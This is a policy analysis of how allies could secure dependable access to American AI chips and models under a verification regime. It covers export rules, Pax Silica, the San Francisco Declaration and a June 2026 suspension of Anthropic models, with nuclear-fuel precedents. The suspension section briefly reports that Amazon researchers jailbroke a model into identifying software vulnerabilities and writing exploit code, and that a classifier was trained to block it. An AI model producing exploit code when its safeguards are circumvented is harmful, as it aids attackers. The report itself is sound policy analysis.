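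Access to findings may matter more to most partners than a seat, since their main danger comes from models trained elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the director-general to promptly send every member the final report of a challenge inspection, along with the views of the requesting and inspected states. The draft by Scher and colleagues sends full findings to Washington and Beijing. Under a similar agreement, a partner could ask for a version of each report that left out trade secrets but showed whether the developer had kept the rules, how much access the inspectors got, and which questions they could not answer.

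Partners with a say over standards would be able to influence inspections before the rules applied to them. The IAEA opened its 1970 talks on the model safeguards agreement to all its members, so West Germany and Italy could negotiate the limits on inspectors before they had designated seats on the Board. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts for technical questions, and any member can propose candidates. Chip engineers from Japan and the Netherlands would have influence on a similar board for AI verification, whatever their governments' voting power. Partners could also ask for a fixed period to comment on each new test or device, and for a published reply.

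A right of appeal would matter most when a partner was about to lose something. Under the IAEA's model agreement, most disputes between a state and the agency go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. But the arbitrators cannot review the Board's most serious finding, that the agency is unable to verify that all nuclear material is accounted for. Otherwise, a state could use an appeal to gain time while it built a bomb.

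A partner that lost its AI certificate could instead appeal to a panel appointed in advance, which would have 60 days to rule. During that time, chips already ordered would keep arriving and inspectors would keep their access. If the panel missed its deadline, the original decision would stand. This would prevent anyone from escaping a ruling by leaving the panel without judges, as has happened at the WTO.

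## Whether partners can rely on promised access to American AI

The US government can restrict sales of chips and models by administrative order. Companies have to obey at once, and no outside panel can overrule the decision. A partner that admits inspectors in exchange for American technology therefore depends on American policy staying steady. That policy has changed several times since January 2025, and in June 2026 foreign users lost access to two of the best models within hours.

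### From published tiers to separate deals

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world into three groups of chip buyers.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Most other states | About 120, including India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with exceptions |
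| States under an American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none |

The exceptions for the middle group were generous. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, and a government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Companies that met American security standards could apply for much larger quantities.

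The rule was the closest Washington has come to the certification schemes that researchers have proposed, because it set out what countries and companies had to do and what they would get in return. But the United States alone set the standards and decided which countries went in which group. It put ten members of the European Union in the first group and seventeen in the second, although goods move freely within the EU.

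On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. India and Poland no longer faced a cap, but they lost a published route to more chips. Older licensing requirements still applied to the Gulf states.

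While touring the Gulf, Donald Trump announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. According to press reports, a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. In return, the UAE promised to keep the chips from reaching China, align its security rules with American ones, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

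American officials held back the chip licences for months, reportedly while they waited for the Emirati investments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 itself and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of the 100,000 a year in the preliminary agreement. G42 had begun replacing its Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments almost two years before the approval to satisfy Washington.

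The Gulf deals are good evidence that access to chips can persuade a government to accept checks. They also show that such checks can be one-sided, since the Emirates learn nothing about American data centres. G42 made most of its concessions first, so it had little left to withhold when the licences were late.

Britain's agreement failed for a different reason. In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and American companies announced large investment plans alongside it. The memorandum was not legally binding and linked cooperation to progress on a wider trade deal. Washington suspended it in December, after disagreements over issues including food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies. If an AI agreement allowed such links, the cost of a partner's obligations (*C* in the joining condition) could rise after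 it had signed.

### What Pax Silica offers its members

The State Department returned to a group approach in December 2025 with Pax Silica, in which partners cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Washington says members must meet strict standards, but it seems to apply them flexibly. The initiative had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Kazakhstan, which joined China's rival organisation within weeks of joining Pax Silica.

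If Washington enforced its draft letter against "duplicative initiatives", members would depend more on the United States, but American supplies would be no more reliable. A government could reasonably ask for a firm supply commitment before giving up its alternatives.

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats the security of AI technology and infrastructure as a shared responsibility. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the United States and nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) names the same ten countries, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also counts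 ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrongly gives the number of partners as eight.

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were also expecting to sign the declaration on AI supply chain security within days, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news article drawing on the Financial Times. Some EU members worried that Washington's broad terms would limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy. The declaration's term "sensitive technology" covers software, materials and know-how, as well as the parts and equipment needed to make them.

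The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. They did not agree on a common list of controlled goods or on binding export restrictions. The declaration also does not guarantee partners a quantity of chips or a right to use any model. A promise this vague is hard to break, so partners would learn little about American reliability from seeing Washington keep it.

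The money is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. In a separate project closer to verification, the department offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would use cryptography to confirm what is in a shipment and AI to identify risky cargo. Customs officers could use it to look for smuggled chips. Companies with trusted status would get faster clearance, a small but visible reward for accepting checks.

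### Rules on where chips are and who uses them

A new American rule on remote access took effect four days after the signing in San Francisco. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import.

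The rule closes a gap, but Washington issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments. A data-centre owner in Malaysia or Japan could have signed leases with Chinese customers under the old terms and then found that it needed American permission. To comply, owners will have to know who their customers are and be able to prove it, so partner countries are taking on a form of verification they did not negotiate.

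Compulsory location checks would go further. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require, within six months of becoming law, that exported AI chips have a way to confirm their location. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays. A year later Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

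Partners could accept such checks without giving up much, since the remote method gives only a rough location. In return, they could ask for a better promise of supply or equal checks on chips in the United States. But if Congress first makes location checks a condition of every sale, partners will have to accept the checks anyway and can no longer trade them for these concessions.

### The suspension of June 2026

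Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to its strongest models so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important software. About 50 organisations joined in April 2026 and received Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June the company added about 150 more from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal.

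Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access. For a short time, allies had much of what an AI security assurance might offer, because they got early use of a defensive model in return for meeting a security standard.

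On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

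The government cited national security. It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models by phrasing requests so that the safeguards fail (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic considered the danger small. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If its tests were right, the order denied allies an ability that an attacker could get from a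 Chinese model.

The controls lasted 18 days, but some users regained access sooner than others. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

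Some organisations may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed they still had it, and cites a Bloomberg report that ENISA had lost its access. If both reports are right, an EU agency that had passed Anthropic's checks lost a tool that American companies kept.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and to lend staff and computing power for testing them. American officials therefore gained more oversight of Anthropic's models. Allied governments received no comparable right, even though their defenders had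 also lost access.

### How allies reacted

The order treated Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy the same as countries that are not allies, despite their intelligence ties with Washington. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were turning to European companies. French politicians from the far right to the far left took the ban as proof that Europe could not depend on foreign suppliers, according to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni.

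British analysts focused more on how Washington had acted. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the repeated changes of direction and notes that the ban hit cyber defenders in partner countries. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests the order may be only the start of a wider effort to treat AI development as a security matter. That seems plausible, since a government-mandated preview also preceded OpenAI's release of its GPT-5.6 models in July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which mentions the preview, argues that such restrictions give other states a strong reason to develop their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers.

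These reactions are easier to document than any lasting change in policy. Japan, South Korea and Britain all signed the San Francisco Declaration five months later. But signing required little of them, so it shows only that they still wanted to work with Washington. Only a more demanding commitment, such as opening a data centre to inspectors, would show that they trusted American promises.

The harm from an 18-day interruption, about 5 per cent of a year, depends on the user. A company that used Fable 5 to write software could switch to another model and lose some time, while a hospital network in the middle of a cyberattack could lose much more. The risk also adds up over a long agreement. With the starting numbers in the joining condition, a state needs at least a 70 per cent chance that the promise will hold. Over five years, that means the risk of failure can be only about 7 per cent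 a year (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.7). Few governments would rate American policy since January 2025 as that dependable.

### When Washington changed the terms for nuclear fuel

Allies had a similar experience with nuclear fuel. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that contained American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978. After a transition of up to two years, countries without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities to keep receiving American nuclear exports. They would also need American consent to reprocess spent fuel, a step that separates out plutonium. The law required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to include the new terms.

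In 1963 the United States agreed by contract to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. Although India refused to open its other nuclear sites to inspection, President Carter approved two more shipments in 1980, and the Senate came within two votes of stopping them. In the end the contract was not enough to keep American fuel coming, but Washington arranged for France to take over the supply.

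Euratom, the European nuclear community, did much better under the same law. It was a large market full of American allies, and it could increasingly buy from its own members. The United States stopped exports to Euratom in April 1978 because it had not agreed to renegotiate, and resumed them in July after it agreed to talks. The talks dragged on, and American presidents waived the consent requirement for Euratom every year from 1980 to 1995.

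The dates mostly rule out the 1978 law as the reason allies began enriching their own uranium. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to build centrifuge plants together in 1970. France and several partners founded the Eurodif enrichment company in 1973. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants had no spare capacity, which gave customers a much more direct reason to look elsewhere. Eurodif's plant started up in 1979, but its owners had committed the money years before.

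The law may have had more influence on Japan, but at most it probably strengthened a decision Japan had already made. Japan had made centrifuges a national project in the early 1970s, and the 1973 oil crisis had given it other reasons to want its own fuel. It opened a pilot enrichment plant in 1979 and a commercial one in 1992.

Building their own plants reduced American influence over these allies, because Washington's consent rights applied only to material and equipment connected with the United States. But the allies did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or expel inspectors. Similarly, if Japan and Europe trained good AI models of their own, they might still accept AI verification, but an American offer of access would be a weaker incentive. Developing those models would take years, during which Japan and Europe would have to rely on American models they no longer fully trusted.

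### Washington's case for keeping discretion

American officials have good reasons not to promise unconditional access. Developers often discover what a model can do only after its release, and Anthropic concedes that no model is likely to resist every jailbreak. If a new technique let anyone use Fable 5 to attack power grids, having to give partners a month's notice before suspending access would leave the model available to attackers for that month.

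A supplier that can never stop deliveries has no leverage. Washington persuaded Taiwan to give up suspicious nuclear work partly because Taiwan needed American fuel. If the United States had been bound to supply India for thirty years whatever India did, it would have had to keep fuelling India's nuclear programme just after India tested a bomb. Every scheme that makes chips conditional on inspection likewise assumes that the supplier can refuse them to a country that cheats.

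The risk also varies by partner. Data centres in Norway and the Emirates may hold identical chips, but the two countries have different ties to China. A rule that treated them alike might be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The 2025 tier rule offended many governments by trying to settle such questions in advance.

These arguments justify a power to stop access quickly when there is a specific danger. They offer less support for the June order, which cut off allied defenders along with possible attackers. The fix was a narrow filter, which the company could perhaps have added while vetted users kept working. Washington could keep its emergency power and still accept limits on using it against partners in good standing.

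### Ways to make a promise hold

Several arrangements could make American promises more dependable. The June 2026 order is a useful test of them because it came suddenly and from a government that remained on good terms with most of the countries it affected.

| Arrangement | What it could have done in June 2026 | What it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on access | Forced Washington to consult or pay compensation | The order itself, if the treaty had a broad security exception |
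| Contract with a developer | Secured refunds or a place near the front of the queue | The shutdown, because the developer had to obey |
| Model copy on partner soil | Kept the model physically available | Legal penalties for using it, and loss of updates |
| Thirty days' notice | Covered the whole dispute | A cut-off that lasted longer |
| List of approved allied users | Kept vetted defenders online | The loss of Fable 5 for the public |
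| Shared reserve | Supplied an older model for urgent work | The loss of the newest models |

A treaty is harder to reverse than an executive order because it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and a later president would inherit it. A treaty would therefore protect partners mainly against a change of government, which was not the problem in June. The United States can also leave treaties, as it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A treaty would help more if it defined an emergency narrowly and set a deadline for consultations, which the Budapest Memorandum did not do. If the United States missed the deadline, partners could suspend inspections of their own sites.

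Contracts with developers, such as those in the compute-for-access proposal, would have done little to protect partners' access. Commercial contracts commonly excuse a company from its obligations when it has to obey a government order. A promise of equal treatment with American customers doesn't help when those customers lose access too. A contract could still require the developer to request an exemption for its customers.

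Chips on partner soil kept running in June because the order did not apply to them. A Japanese data centre could have switched to another model. A copy of Fable 5 stored there would have been more useful, but its value would have depended largely on who controlled it. An American company running the site would have had to shut the model down. A licensed Japanese organisation, as in Belfield's joint project, could have kept using it, but would have risked American penalties and received no further updates. Most governments would hesitate to do that over an 18-day dispute, but they might do it in a war.

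Notice would have worked best in this case. A 30-day notice period starting on 12 June would have lasted until 12 July, after the dispute ended on 30 June. To meet Washington's concern about real emergencies, an agreement could let it block a specific dangerous use at once but require notice before it withdrew a whole model. The agreement could also let Washington suspend a model immediately for, say, 72 hours, and extend the suspension only if it showed its evidence to partners' technical experts. Partners with their own testing institutes could judge that evidence.

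Everyone lost access because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, and a list of approved users would address that problem. ENISA and the other Glasswing members had already passed a security check. If allied governments had confirmed the identities of the people using the model, and the order had exempted those users, they could have kept working. Partners would benefit directly from verification, because the records used to reassure Washington would also protect their access. But the agreement would have to include the exemption, since Washington knew about the Glasswing partners in June and did not exempt the foreign ones.

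Nuclear fuel provides a model for a reserve. The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium at Oskemen in Kazakhstan. The bank received its first delivery in October 2019 and holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country can buy from it at market prices if an exceptional disruption has cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. The country must also have a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved questions about its compliance. The head of the agency applies criteria that the Board approved in advance, so a supplier cannot veto a sale during a dispute.

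An AI reserve could hold computing power and copies of several models in a few countries, under joint guard. Members that had passed their inspections could use it if a supplier cut them off for political reasons. The reserve would be harder to maintain than a stock of uranium, which can be stored for decades, because a model can become outdated within months. Developers would have to add new versions regularly, and the US government would have to license their export. Even an older model would have helped in June, though. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 could do the routine defensive work that had prompted the order.

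Washington might support such a reserve despite losing some leverage. It paid about a third of the $150 million that donors raised for the uranium bank, even though the bank also protects countries if the United States cuts off their fuel. Washington contributed because a country with assured fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. A reserve of AI models could similarly weaken a country's case for starting its own frontier project, leaving the United States with one fewer developer to worry about.
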